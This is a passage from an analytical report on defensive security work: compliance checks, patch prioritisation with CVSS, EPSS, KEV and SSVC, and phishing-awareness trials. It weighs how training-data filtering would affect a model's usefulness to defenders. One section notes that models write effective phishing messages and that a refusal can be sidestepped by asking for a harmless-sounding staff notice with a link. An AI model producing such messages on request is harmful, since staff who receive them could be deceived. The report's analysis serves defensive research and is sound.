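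Compliance checks can also give credit for unverified claims. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues found that their system accepted evidence a company had merely declared. Saha and Shukla warn that a policy may describe a practice well without showing that anyone carries it out.

The evidence on the other side is more indirect. When Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues applied their system to security data from Prometheus, an open-source project, it found two genuine weaknesses. The project depended on components with unfixed vulnerabilities, and it published releases without the digital signatures that let users check that nobody has tampered with the software. Saha and Shukla also cite research showing that organisations changed their spending on IT and security after states passed laws against phishing. That suggests outside requirements can change what organisations do, although a change in spending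 doesn't necessarily improve protection.

None of these works compares the number of break-ins at certified and uncertified companies. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. SolarWinds shows that a certified company can suffer a serious breach, but a single case can't show whether certification makes breaches less common.

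The value of compliance work probably depends on what the auditor accepts as evidence. If a signed statement that the firm tests its backups is enough, the work might achieve nothing. A quarterly restore test is useful even if the certificate is not, because it shows the IT manager whether the backups work before the firm needs them. A model that knows little about attacks could draft the documents for either kind of evidence, so the administrator still has to insist on the test.

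## Patch deployment: updating a thousand machines

The hotel chain that asked for the firm's certificate has far more computers than the firm does. Suppose it runs 1,000 machines: 850 desktops and laptops, 130 internal servers, and 20 machines that anyone on the internet can reach. Its scanner reports 400 open CVE records, each a known software vulnerability that the chain hasn't yet fixed. For most, the software's maker has published a patch, an update that removes the flaw. The chain's patch manager has to install these updates on the right machines without stopping guests from checking in.

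*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) treats patching as preventive maintenance. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) calls it a cost of doing business, but notes that business owners and security staff often disagree about its value and timing. Both sides have a point. A patch can break a working machine today, while the flaw it fixes may never cause harm.

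### From 400 records to 45 updates

The patch manager starts with an inventory of the machines, the programs on them and each program's version. Software reports most of this automatically, but it misses machines that are switched off, such as a laptop that has spent three months in a drawer.

He then matches the inventory against advisories, the notices in which makers say which versions have a flaw and which version fixes it. If versions 4.2.0 to 4.2.6 of a program are vulnerable, he looks for machines that run them. Linux distributors often copy a fix into an older version of a program but keep the old main version number, so comparing version numbers alone flags a flaw that is already fixed. The distributor's own advisory shows which of its packages have the fix, and checking it is level 0 work, like the rest of the matching.

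Keeping track of which flaws need patching has become harder since April 2026, because the public data have gaps. NIST used to add details to the CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database, but submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reported that NIST now adds details automatically only for flaws that attackers are known to use, software the federal government uses, and critical software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the other records lack the severity scores and product data that security teams rely on. Some flaws have no record at all. In October, Empirical Security, a company that works on predicting attacks, counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that had appeared in public without a record. Tools that read only the CVE list miss these flaws, so the patch manager should also subscribe to software makers' advisories.

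Finally, the patch manager groups the records by update. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, calls the number of bugs a misleading measure because one update can contain up to 1,000 fixes. Suppose the monthly Windows update fixes 250 of the chain's 400 vulnerabilities, and 44 smaller updates fix the other 150. The patch manager then has 45 updates to install, and the most urgent flaw each one fixes sets its deadline.

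### Four ranking signals

**CVSS**, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the score depends mainly on how bad exploitation would be, how complex it is, what privileges it requires, and how it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score doesn't show whether anyone is using the flaw. A 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks is less dangerous than a 6.5 that ransomware gangs are exploiting. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, also describes CVSS as a measure of severity, not risk.

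**EPSS**, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Scores often come with a percentile, which is easy to confuse with the probability. In an example from GitHub (2024), a flaw has a 90.534% chance of exploitation and is at the 95th percentile, meaning it is more likely to be exploited than 95% of other vulnerabilities. The system learns from observed attacks, and *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reported that these involved around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month. A fifth version came out in June 2026, and Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a 23% improvement, though the company helped create the system. The probability covers attacks anywhere in the world, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that the chain has a 35% chance of being attacked.

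**The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV)**, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) since 2021, lists flaws that attackers have already used. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw has been exploited, but an unlisted flaw may have been exploited too. The security company VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as bait. In the first half of 2026, attacks on these machines used 61 newly exploited vulnerabilities, only 12 of which were in CISA's catalogue, according to *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). VulnCheck sells a fuller list, so it has a commercial interest in reporting this gap.

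**SSVC**, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, produces a decision instead of a score. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an order to civilian federal agencies, uses a version with four questions:

- Can the public reach the affected machine?
- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalogue?
- Could an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

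Each of the 16 combinations of answers has a deadline. CyberScoop reported that CISA issued the order in June 2026 and gave agencies 180 days to start meeting the deadlines, so they have until 7 December. The order doesn't bind a hotel chain, but the chain can still use the same table.

### Ranking five vulnerabilities

Here are five invented vulnerabilities from the chain's list. The deadlines come from CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*.

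| Affected software | CVSS | EPSS | In KEV | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for staff working from home | 8.8 | 90% | Yes | Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Plugin on the public website | 7.5 | 35% | No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Word processor on 850 computers | 7.8 | 8% | Yes | No | No | Total | 14 days |
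| Internal reporting server | 9.8 | 0.5% | No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| Print manager | 6.5 | 0.1% | No | No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade |

If the patch manager sorted by CVSS alone, he would start with the reporting server, even though people outside the chain can't reach it and attackers don't seem to be using its flaw. The decision table puts it fourth and the gateway first.

The plugin and the word processor are tied in the table. The plugin has the higher EPSS score, but the word processor is in the KEV catalogue. He can break the tie by starting with the one that takes less effort. The plugin is on one machine and takes an hour to update, so he does it on Monday morning and starts testing the word processor that afternoon.

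Deadlines can also change while he works. If he takes the gateway off the internet, its deadline becomes 14 days. If CISA adds the plugin's flaw to the catalogue, the deadline for fixing that flaw shrinks to three days. The reporting server's deadline would fall from 60 days to three if a colleague opened the server to the internet for a contractor, even though the flaw would be the same.

Few cases are that urgent. At one large agency, CISA found that only 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). This would save the chain less work than it seems to, because the monthly Windows update fixes urgent and less urgent flaws together.

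### Other people's attack knowledge

Someone had to understand attacks to produce these signals. Answering "yes" to the question about automation, for example, takes at least level 2 knowledge, because an analyst has to judge whether an attacker could reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it. The patch manager receives only the answers. A sample record in Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* has three entries: exploitation is active, automation is not possible, and the impact is total. To act on it, the patch manager has to know that attackers are using a flaw and which update stops them, which is level 1 knowledge.

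He has to answer the question about exposure himself, because no feed of vulnerability data can show which of an organisation's machines the public can reach (Verma and Hindman, 2026, *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE*). He needs to know the chain's network, including any test website that somebody forgot to take down, but not how anyone would attack it.

The other answers are sometimes missing. CISA says in its order that it publishes them for every CVE number, but Garrity put coverage at 45.8% in June, and Verma and Hindman also put it below half. Both sources come from security vendors, and VulnCheck sells the missing answers. If their estimates are right, someone has to judge automation and impact by hand for most vulnerabilities, which is level 2 work.

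In the decision table, if a flaw isn't in the KEV catalogue, the missing answers can move the deadline for a publicly exposed machine between three days and 60, but for an internal machine only between 60 days and the next upgrade. The chain can therefore assume the worst for its 980 internal machines with fairly little extra work, and ask a specialist only about the 20 exposed ones.

### Testing, staged rollout and rollback

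Before installing an update widely, the patch manager tries it on a spare reception computer and checks that the booking program, card reader and printer still work. He then releases it to 10 machines, then to 100, then to the remaining 890.

If an update breaks 2% of machines at random, the chance that a group of *n* machines shows no failures is 0.98^*n*, which is 82% for 10 machines and 13% for 100. The problem would probably go unnoticed in a group of 10 but show up in a group of 100, before the update reached the rest of the chain. Real failures are rarely random, though. An update might break every computer with a particular card reader and no others, so the early groups should include at least one machine of each kind.

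He also decides in advance when to stop and how to undo the update. On a laptop, he can usually uninstall it. On a server, he can save a copy of the whole system first. Some updates convert a database into a form that the old program can't read. He can only undo those by restoring a backup, which loses every booking made since it was taken. Rolling back also reopens the vulnerability, so he puts the CVE record back on his list, with its deadline unchanged.

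The last step is to confirm that the update took effect. An installer may report success while the old program keeps running until the next restart. After a rollout to all 1,000 machines, a new scan might show that 955 run the fixed version, 30 need a restart and 15 haven't connected to the network. Closing the record at that point would leave 45 machines vulnerable.

A model with no attack knowledge could in principle write the installation scripts, read the error logs and track down the missing machines. There is little public evidence on how well models run the whole cycle. The closest is Hamara and colleagues' experiment, which covered only three servers and so did not test staged updates across a large fleet. A useful trial of patching agents would count the machines they broke and the records they wrongly closed, as well as the patches they installed.

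### How fast defenders and attackers move

Organisations were taking longer to patch even before the number of reported vulnerabilities jumped in 2026. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found in its 2026 edition that the median time to patch had risen from 32 to 43 days, according to Tenable (2026). Attackers most often got in by exploiting a vulnerability, as they did in 31% of breaches. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

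Verizon's study covers incidents up to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so it doesn't measure the effects of this year's models. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation more to organisations falling behind on patches than to attackers' use of AI.

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit flaws seem to contradict each other. Garrity found that the median time from a CVE record's publication to the first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google estimates that in 2018 the average flaw was exploited 63 days after its patch came out, and in 2025 seven days before.

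The figures differ partly because Garrity counts from the CVE record and Google counts from the patch. Google also uses a mean, which a few early attacks can lower considerably. If attackers exploited one flaw 100 days before its patch and three others 10, 20 and 42 days after theirs, the mean would be 7 days before the patch, but the median would be 15 days after it.

A more useful measure for the chain is how many attacks a given patching speed would beat. In Garrity's data, 23% of newly exploited vulnerabilities had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their records appeared. If each patch came out on the same day as its record, a team that patched everything within three days would have fixed at most 77% of them before the first known attack. A team that took 43 days would have fixed about half in time, because the median time to the first known attack was 80 days. These are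 the first attacks seen anywhere, so a hotel chain would usually have a little longer.

### The flood of reports in 2026

By 14 November 2026, one public count of the year's CVE records had reached 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, and VulnCheck's count had passed 100,000 (Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives both counts). Forecasters underestimated the rise. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that at mid-year, records were running more than 46% above the original forecast from FIRST, the incident responders' association, but the data then pointed to only about 66,000 for the year. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new records to people searching code with AI. Anthropic's search programme, Glasswing, accounts for only about 0.5% of them.

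It is less clear whether attacks have risen as much. VulnCheck counted 10% more newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, while CVE records rose by 45%. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help, which is close to the rate for all flaws. Google, however, found that exploitation had grown by almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. It also found that AI-discovered flaws are more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*. The sources count different things over different periods, and evidence of exploitation often appears months late, so Garrity's VulnCheck figures may get worse.

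Patching teams' workload is growing. Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 vulnerabilities in June and then 622 in July, according to CyberScoop (2026). Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found, and that outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within a week in November. They take the outages as a sign that rushed patching is breaking systems, which is plausible but not established.

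Short deadlines leave less time for testing. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline two days away for flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. A schedule that involves watching 100 machines for a week can't meet that deadline. But all but one of the combinations with a three-day deadline involve a publicly exposed machine. The chain has only 20 of those, so it can keep its slower schedule for nearly all of its desktops and laptops.

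### Reading an advisory without having seen CVE records

A wide filter that removed all CVE records from training data, as ShayBenMoshe proposed, would leave a model without information about particular vulnerabilities. This would matter less because the patch manager should give any model the current advisory anyway. No model's training data covers vulnerabilities found after it was collected, and 2026 alone has produced twice as many records as the year before. Old advisories also change, for example when a maker discovers that its first patch was incomplete and names a later version. Without the current advisory, an unfiltered model might confidently name the version with the incomplete patch.

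The greater loss would be familiarity with how people write advisories. Many contain a CVSS code such as "AV:N/PR:N", in which the first N stands for "network" (an attacker can work remotely) and the second for "none" (the attacker needs no account). A model that had rarely seen such codes might confuse the two. It might also overlook the difference between "before 4.2.6" and "through 4.2.6", and tell the patch manager that a vulnerable machine is safe. Nobody seems to have measured how often a filtered model would make these mistakes.

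Much of the patch manager's reading is as easy as the test that O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models. The advisory states the affected versions, the fixed version and whether the machine must restart, and the model only has to find these details. Ordinary software can then check the version numbers against the inventory. Most of the model's mistakes should be easy to prevent by adding a page of definitions to the prompt along with the advisory.

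Giving a model the advisory helps less when the advisory doesn't contain the answer. Suppose CISA hasn't labelled a flaw in the chain's website, and the advisory says only that two requests arriving at almost the same time can confuse the login system. To decide whether an attacker could automate this, someone has to know how such flaws behave and whether repeated attempts make success reliable. A glossary entry wouldn't give a model enough to judge that. A model trained with a narrow filter could probably help, since it would still have level 2 knowledge.

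### When there is no patch, or nobody can install it

Sometimes attackers find a flaw before the software's maker does, so no patch exists yet. In other cases a patch exists but the chain can't use it, perhaps because it breaks the booking program or because a device's manufacturer has gone out of business. The patch manager then needs a workaround, a change that makes the flaw harder to exploit without removing it.

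The crudest workarounds need only level 1 knowledge. Agencies can meet CISA's three-day deadline by patching the vulnerable system, disabling it or taking it off the internet, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026). The maker may also recommend a specific change, such as turning off one feature until the patch arrives. Following that advice is much like following a configuration baseline.

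Choosing a workaround without such advice is harder. Suppose a server that programs the hotels' key cards has a flaw in its administration page, and its manufacturer no longer exists. The chain can't disconnect the server, because guests would be locked out of their rooms. The patch manager could block the page for everyone except two reception computers. That helps only if attackers can't reach the flaw through the door locks' connection or by taking over a reception computer. To find out, he needs to know how the attack works, which is level 2 knowledge. A model trained with a wide filter might approve the plan because restricting access is usually good advice. Testing the block properly means trying the attack against it, which takes level 3 knowledge and a specialist.

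The gateway also needs a specialist, even though it has a patch. Attackers were already using the flaw, and the patch won't remove anyone who got in before the patch manager installed it, so the patching deadline comes with a check for intruders. Someone has to search the gateway's records for signs of a break-in, and they can't work out what those signs look like from the flaw's name and the version that fixes it.

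## User awareness: teaching staff to handle suspicious messages

A fully patched computer doesn't protect an employee who types her password into a fake login page. Attackers send phishing messages to get people to do this sort of thing, posing as a colleague, a bank or the IT department. A written policy can require staff to report such messages, but staff have to notice them first. Many organisations therefore run a yearly security course and send staff harmless imitations of phishing. An employee who clicks the link in a practice message fails the test and usually lands on a page that explains what she missed.

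Suppose a hospital with 2,000 staff does both, and its training officer wants a language model's help. The work has four parts:

| Part | What the model would do | Attack knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the risk | Write a lesson on what phishing is and which habits stop it | Level 1 |
| Teaching a reporting habit | Write instructions for the "report" button and a monthly reminder to use it | Level 1 |
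| Writing practice messages | Write a believable message that staff ought to distrust | Level 2 |
| Measuring results | Compare how often trained and untrained staff click | Level 0 |

The lesson reaches level 2 if it explains how the deception works, for example that an attacker can register a web address that differs from the hospital's by one letter. Staff don't need to know this to follow the advice to type the hospital's address themselves.

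### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) examines a very similar programme at a large US medical centre. The centre sent 19,789 employees one practice message a month for eight months in 2023. It randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups, which saw different pages after clicking. Static pages contained written tips, and interactive pages contained questions. The "contextual" versions were about the message the employee had just clicked on.

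| Group | Average failure rate | Training pages completed |
|---|---|---|
| Control (an error page) | 13.8% | None shown |
| Generic static | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| Generic interactive | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Contextual static | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Contextual interactive | 12.1% | 23.5% |

The failure rates in the table are simple averages over the trial's ten different messages. The trained groups' average was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for differences such as which messages people received, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of failing by 9.5%, a statistically significant but small effect.

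The difference is even smaller for an attacker, who may need only one click. If 20 people receive a message and each decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 95% at the control group's failure rate and 92% at the trained groups' rate.

The yearly course showed no clear benefit either. Employees who had finished it within the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue. Everyone had to take the course, so the study couldn't compare them with people who never had.

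At first glance, interactive training seems better than static training. Employees who had completed an interactive page had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had seen one without completing it, whereas each additional static page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Ho and colleagues take this contrast as some evidence that interactive training teaches people something. If careful people were simply more likely to complete training, those who completed static pages should also have failed less often.

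That argument is fairly weak because employees chose whether to complete a page. Completing an interactive page meant answering every question, while completing a static one only meant scrolling through it, so those who completed interactive pages may have been more careful people. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and the average failure rates of the static and interactive groups differed by less than 0.1 points. Interactive pages might still work better if more people finished them, but over half of all training sessions ended within 10 seconds.

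### Why other studies find larger effects

Many studies measure what people know, which is easier to change than what they do. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes by about one standard deviation (1.02), a large effect. The estimate for behaviour was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero. The search for studies ended in August 2023 (Leiden Security and Global Affairs, *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*), too early to include the San Diego trial.

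Other studies measure clicks but describe no untrained control group. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a practice message had to complete a short course before returning to work. Successful deceptions halved within six months, but the messages varied widely in difficulty, from one that fooled 36% of its recipients to two that fooled nobody.

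Comparing failure rates from different messages can be misleading, as the San Diego results show. A message about holiday policy fooled 30.8% of recipients, and one about an Outlook password fooled 1.8%. If the hospital sent the first in January and the second in June, the failure rate would fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. The same problem might affect *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions*, which covers 2.9 million practice emails and reports that repeated campaigns were associated with lower odds of clicking.

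The training officer can avoid this mistake by sending the same message to a trained and an untrained group. But she would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.7-point difference from one message, and her hospital is too small for that.

She might also misjudge the people who keep clicking. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university staff. People who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. Most of the gap came from lasting differences between people. The researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by only 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, although the training was meant to lower it.

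When training helps, it may work mostly as a reminder. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three practice messages to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Employees failed a test only if they submitted login details. Among employees who failed at least once, 7.9% of those who got no response failed all three tests, compared with 0.7% of those who saw a training page and 1.5% of those who got only a warning email. Overall, the training page did not prevent significantly more failures than the warning.

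Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder, since few employees read the training material. But their warning also threatened mandatory training and went to the employee's manager, so some of the effect may have come from worry about the manager's reaction. Researchers at Tel Aviv University report a compatible result from an institution with about 5,000 employees, where practice messages helped but the content and timing of the training made no significant difference.

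### Training from a language model

If the content matters so little, a model doesn't need to write excellent lessons to match the training hospitals already use. In Greco, Desolda and colleagues' *Improving Phishing Resilience with AI-Generated Training* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini wrote complete short courses for 480 people recruited online. Each person classified 12 emails as phishing or legitimate before the course and another 12 afterwards.

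In the larger of the two experiments, with 400 people, average accuracy rose from 70–73% to 78–84%, depending on the version of the course. The share of phishing emails that people caught rose from about 75% to 84–89%. Tailoring the course to each person's personality didn't help, and doubling its length from 9 to 18 minutes helped only slightly.

Qu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing*, tested a coaching system in which a model chooses lessons to suit the suspicious emails a user has received. After half an hour of training, 18 students averaged 93 on a 25-question quiz. Another 18 who used a commercial course averaged 85, and 15 with no training averaged 82.

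Both results are encouraging signs that the material is good, but they don't show that staff would click on fewer phishing links at work. Greco and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at sorting emails. Qu and colleagues had one, but their groups were tiny and they measured only quiz answers. People in both studies knew they were looking for phishing, unlike a nurse reading email between patients. Neither study tested whether the gains lasted. A review by Cybersecurity Dive describes an earlier experiment in which people were still better at spotting phishing after four months but not after six.

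None of these trials used a model with filtered training data, but *TrainShield* (2026) describes a design that might suit one. Software detects a risky event, and the prompt describes it to the model, for example as a visit to a phishing page with suspicious hyphens in its address. The model then writes a lesson and a quiz about the event. Because the prompt supplies the level 2 fact, the model mainly has to explain it clearly.

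### Practice messages that an attacker could use

Most of the defensive tasks covered so far produce things of little use to an attacker, such as a server setting or a backup policy. But a practice message good enough to fool the hospital's staff would also fool them if it contained an attacker's link.

Models write phishing messages well. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested such messages on about 7,700 people as part of a university's awareness training. Generic messages drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients, whether a person or a model had written them. Personalised messages drew clicks from 10.0% when a model had personalised them and 24.2% when people had. In a smaller experiment with 101 participants, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) found no such gap, with a click rate of 54%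 for personalised messages from either.

A filter aimed at technical attacks probably wouldn't remove this ability. The two most successful messages in the San Diego trial were about holiday policy and a dress code, which are ordinary topics for a personnel department. A model learns to write staff notices from millions of harmless examples. Removing phishing tutorials might make it worse at judging which stories fool people, but it could still write a convincing notice about annual leave. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove much of the ordinary office writing that makes the model useful.

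Refusals have a similar weakness. A user who wants a phishing message can ask for a notice about annual leave with a link to the new rules, without mentioning deception. The model cannot distinguish this request from a real personnel manager's.

The filter could still make the rest of the attack harder. An attacker has to get the message past the hospital's email filter and build a page that captures passwords, and help with either would take level 3 knowledge. The training officer doesn't need that help, because she can have the hospital's email system let her messages through, as UC San Diego Health did, and her link can lead to a training page. A narrow filter would therefore hardly limit her work here, though it also wouldn't stop an attacker from getting the text.

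### Teaching people to report without tricking them

The training officer may not need a model to write practice messages. UC San Diego Health took its messages from a vendor's library. The case for more realistic messages is that attackers now personalise theirs cheaply, and Czybik and colleagues recommend including personalised examples in awareness training. Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital*, also found that staff were much more likely to act on a customised message than on a general one. That result does not show that practising on customised messages makes people safer.

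Kari Kostiainen, who worked on the Swiss study, told Cybersecurity Dive that instead of tricking staff, "the emphasis could be on reminders and reporting". Reporting, unlike avoiding clicks, doesn't require everyone to succeed. In Hydari and colleagues' data, people reported 5.6% of practice messages. At that rate, a message to all 2,000 hospital staff would produce about 112 reports, and the security team might need only the first few to delete the message from every inbox. An earlier study by the Swiss group, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found that employees' reports allowed fast detection with little extra work, and that people kept reporting over time.

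The content of the training may also matter. Hydari and colleagues found that pages urging people to report messages largely removed the tendency to click again, while pages that pointed out the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. This suggests that the level 1 lesson worked better than the one closer to level 2, but each of the 17 pages followed a different practice message, so the messages themselves could explain some of the difference.

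Reporting works less well against personalised attacks, because if only one nurse receives a message, no colleague can warn her. Someone also has to decide which reported messages are dangerous, and that takes level 2 knowledge.

It is also unclear whether the reminders would work without practice messages. In both the Swiss and the university studies, people saw the warning or the training page because they had just fallen for a practice message. The hospital could try monthly reminders alone, but to find out whether they had worked, it would eventually need to send a believable test message, which could come from a vendor's library.

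### Counting awareness work as defence

Awareness work will probably generate many requests to models, whether or not it protects anyone. The US health department recommends monthly practice phishing campaigns for medium and large healthcare organisations, and many employers require a yearly course. A model without knowledge of attacks could handle most of these requests. But counting a phishing lesson the same as an urgent patch would overstate how useful the model is to defenders, because the lesson may prevent very few break-ins.

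For the same reason, a filter that made models worse at this work would do little damage to security. Even the time a model saves in writing a course is modest compared with the time staff spend taking it. If all 2,000 staff take an 18-minute course, they spend 600 hours on it, however quickly a model wrote it.

The reporting habit could be worth much more than the lessons. Ho and colleagues didn't study reporting, so their 1.7-point result doesn't measure its value. They suggest that technical measures may be a better use of money than lessons for preventing password theft. One such measure is a password manager that fills in a password only at the correct web address, which can protect an employee even after she has clicked a link. Choosing and installing one is level 1 work, so an attack-free model could help with that too.

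## How much of defensive demand these tasks make up

The share of defence that an attack-free model could support depends on whether one counts jobs, working time, requests to models or attacks prevented. It also depends on how much attack knowledge each kind of work takes:

| Work | Usual level | Who supplies the attack knowledge | When the defender needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure configuration | 0–1 | Experts who write baselines | An exception depends on what an attacker could do, or no baseline exists |
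| Access control | 0–1 | Specialists who write rules for checkers | Permissions that are harmless alone become dangerous together |
| Compliance and policy | 0–1 | Authors of standards | Someone has to rank the risk of an intrusion |
| Patch deployment | 0–1 | Analysts who label vulnerabilities, and makers who write advisories | A label or a patch is missing, or an intruder may already be inside |
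| User awareness | 1 | Vendors of lessons and practice messages | Someone has to write a new practice message or judge a reported one |

In each row, specialists have turned their knowledge of attacks into something other people can follow without that knowledge. The last column mostly lists situations the specialists couldn't settle in advance. The table doesn't show how often those situations arise, and it leaves out work such as watching for intruders, which is rarely below level 2.

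### Job postings

CyberSeek, a joint project of NIST's NICE programme and two industry partners, tracks the US market for security jobs. CyberSeek (2025) counted 514,359 postings from May 2024 to April 2025 and matched them to the five NICE categories:

| NICE category | Postings | Share of all labels | Share of all postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and governance | 355,590 | 27.8% | 69.1% |
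| Implementation and operation | 335,993 | 26.2% | 65.3% |
| Design and development | 331,644 | 25.9% | 64.5% |
| Protection and defence | 238,516 | 18.6% | 46.4% |
| Investigation | 19,525 | 1.5% | 3.8% |

Most specialists belong in the last two categories, which received 258,041 of the 1,281,268 labels, or 20%. The average posting has about 2.5 labels, so this share doesn't mean that four-fifths of security jobs need little knowledge of attacks. CyberSeek's *Deciphering the Cybersecurity Job Market* warns readers not to add the categories together for the same reason.

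Protection and defence appears in 46% of postings. Between 46% and 50% have that label, investigation, or both, depending on how much the two labels overlap. So one could conclude from the same data that either a fifth or half of the field needs attack knowledge.

The 20% figure would be right if every job had the same number of labels and divided its time equally between them. The 50% figure is closer to the share of jobs that involve some protection or investigation, even if only for an hour a week. Neither figure measures level 2 work directly. For example, a developer in the design category needs level 2 knowledge to recognise an unfamiliar flaw. The categories also leave out military and intelligence operations, for which NICE now refers readers to a separate US defence framework.

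The staffing firm CyberSN sorts postings differently in its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), which covers 235,786 US postings. The shares add up to about 100%, so CyberSN seems to count each posting once. Offense, Response and Research, the groups most likely to contain specialists, make up 4.6%, 3.6% and 2.3% of postings. Governance, risk and compliance (GRC) makes up 14.8%.

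The level is unclear for the 41.5% of postings that CyberSN puts under Defense, because that category includes both the engineers who run security controls and the analysts who monitor them. The engineers can often manage with level 0 or 1 knowledge, but the analysts often need level 2.

Job titles only partly separate tasks that need little knowledge of attacks from those that need more. Crouse (2025), in *Which Top Cybersecurity Role of 2024 Was Featured in 64,000+ Job Postings?*, reports earlier CyberSN data in which employers advertised for 64,300 security engineers, 45,496 security analysts and 12,223 engineers who manage identities and access. Markovic (2026), in *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*, reports that 16% of security postings across the G7 countries were for a combined "engineer/analyst" role and another 12% were for analysts in a security operations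 centre (SOC), the team that watches for intrusions and investigates alerts.

Security hiring is shifting towards paperwork. Zorz (2026) reports in *The cyber talent shortage?* that the share of postings in governance, risk and compliance (GRC) rose from 9.4% in 2023 to 14.8% in 2026, while Defense fell from 47.1% to 41.5%. Postings for penetration testers fell by nearly half in a year. But much of GRC's growth came from postings for lawyers, who may want different help from a model than an administrator preparing for an audit would.

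Postings are also a poor guide to what people will ask of models. They show whom employers want to hire, and employers may stop hiring for work that models now do. Markovic describes AI systems taking over repetitive parts of the SOC analyst's job, including the initial sorting of alerts. If that continues, postings for analysts could fall while models do more level 2 work.

### Tasks and working time

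A better measure would be the hours defenders spend on each task. The US occupational database O*NET comes fairly close, because it breaks jobs into tasks and rates their importance. Its entry for *Information Security Analysts* lists 11 core tasks.

Eight of them look like level 0 or 1 work:

- planning how to safeguard files and cope with emergencies
- following virus reports to decide when to update protection
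- encrypting data and setting up firewalls
- updating security files when software or access rights change
- documenting policies, procedures and tests
- discussing access needs and other issues with users
- coordinating the introduction of new systems
- training users

The other three tasks can reach level 2. They are assessing risks and testing security measures, reviewing violations of security procedures, and monitoring how people use files. The analyst may only need to find out who opened a file without permission, but she may also need to recognise an intruder using an employee's account.

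The eight simpler tasks account for 614 of the 840 total importance points across all 11 tasks, or 73%. This is not the share of time an analyst spends on them. The scores run only from 70 to 85, so weighting by importance gives almost the same result as counting tasks (8 out of 11, also 73%). The result therefore depends heavily on how O*NET divides the job into tasks. If it split "assess risks and test security measures" into two tasks, each with the original score, the simpler tasks' share would fall to 67% without any change in the work analysts do.

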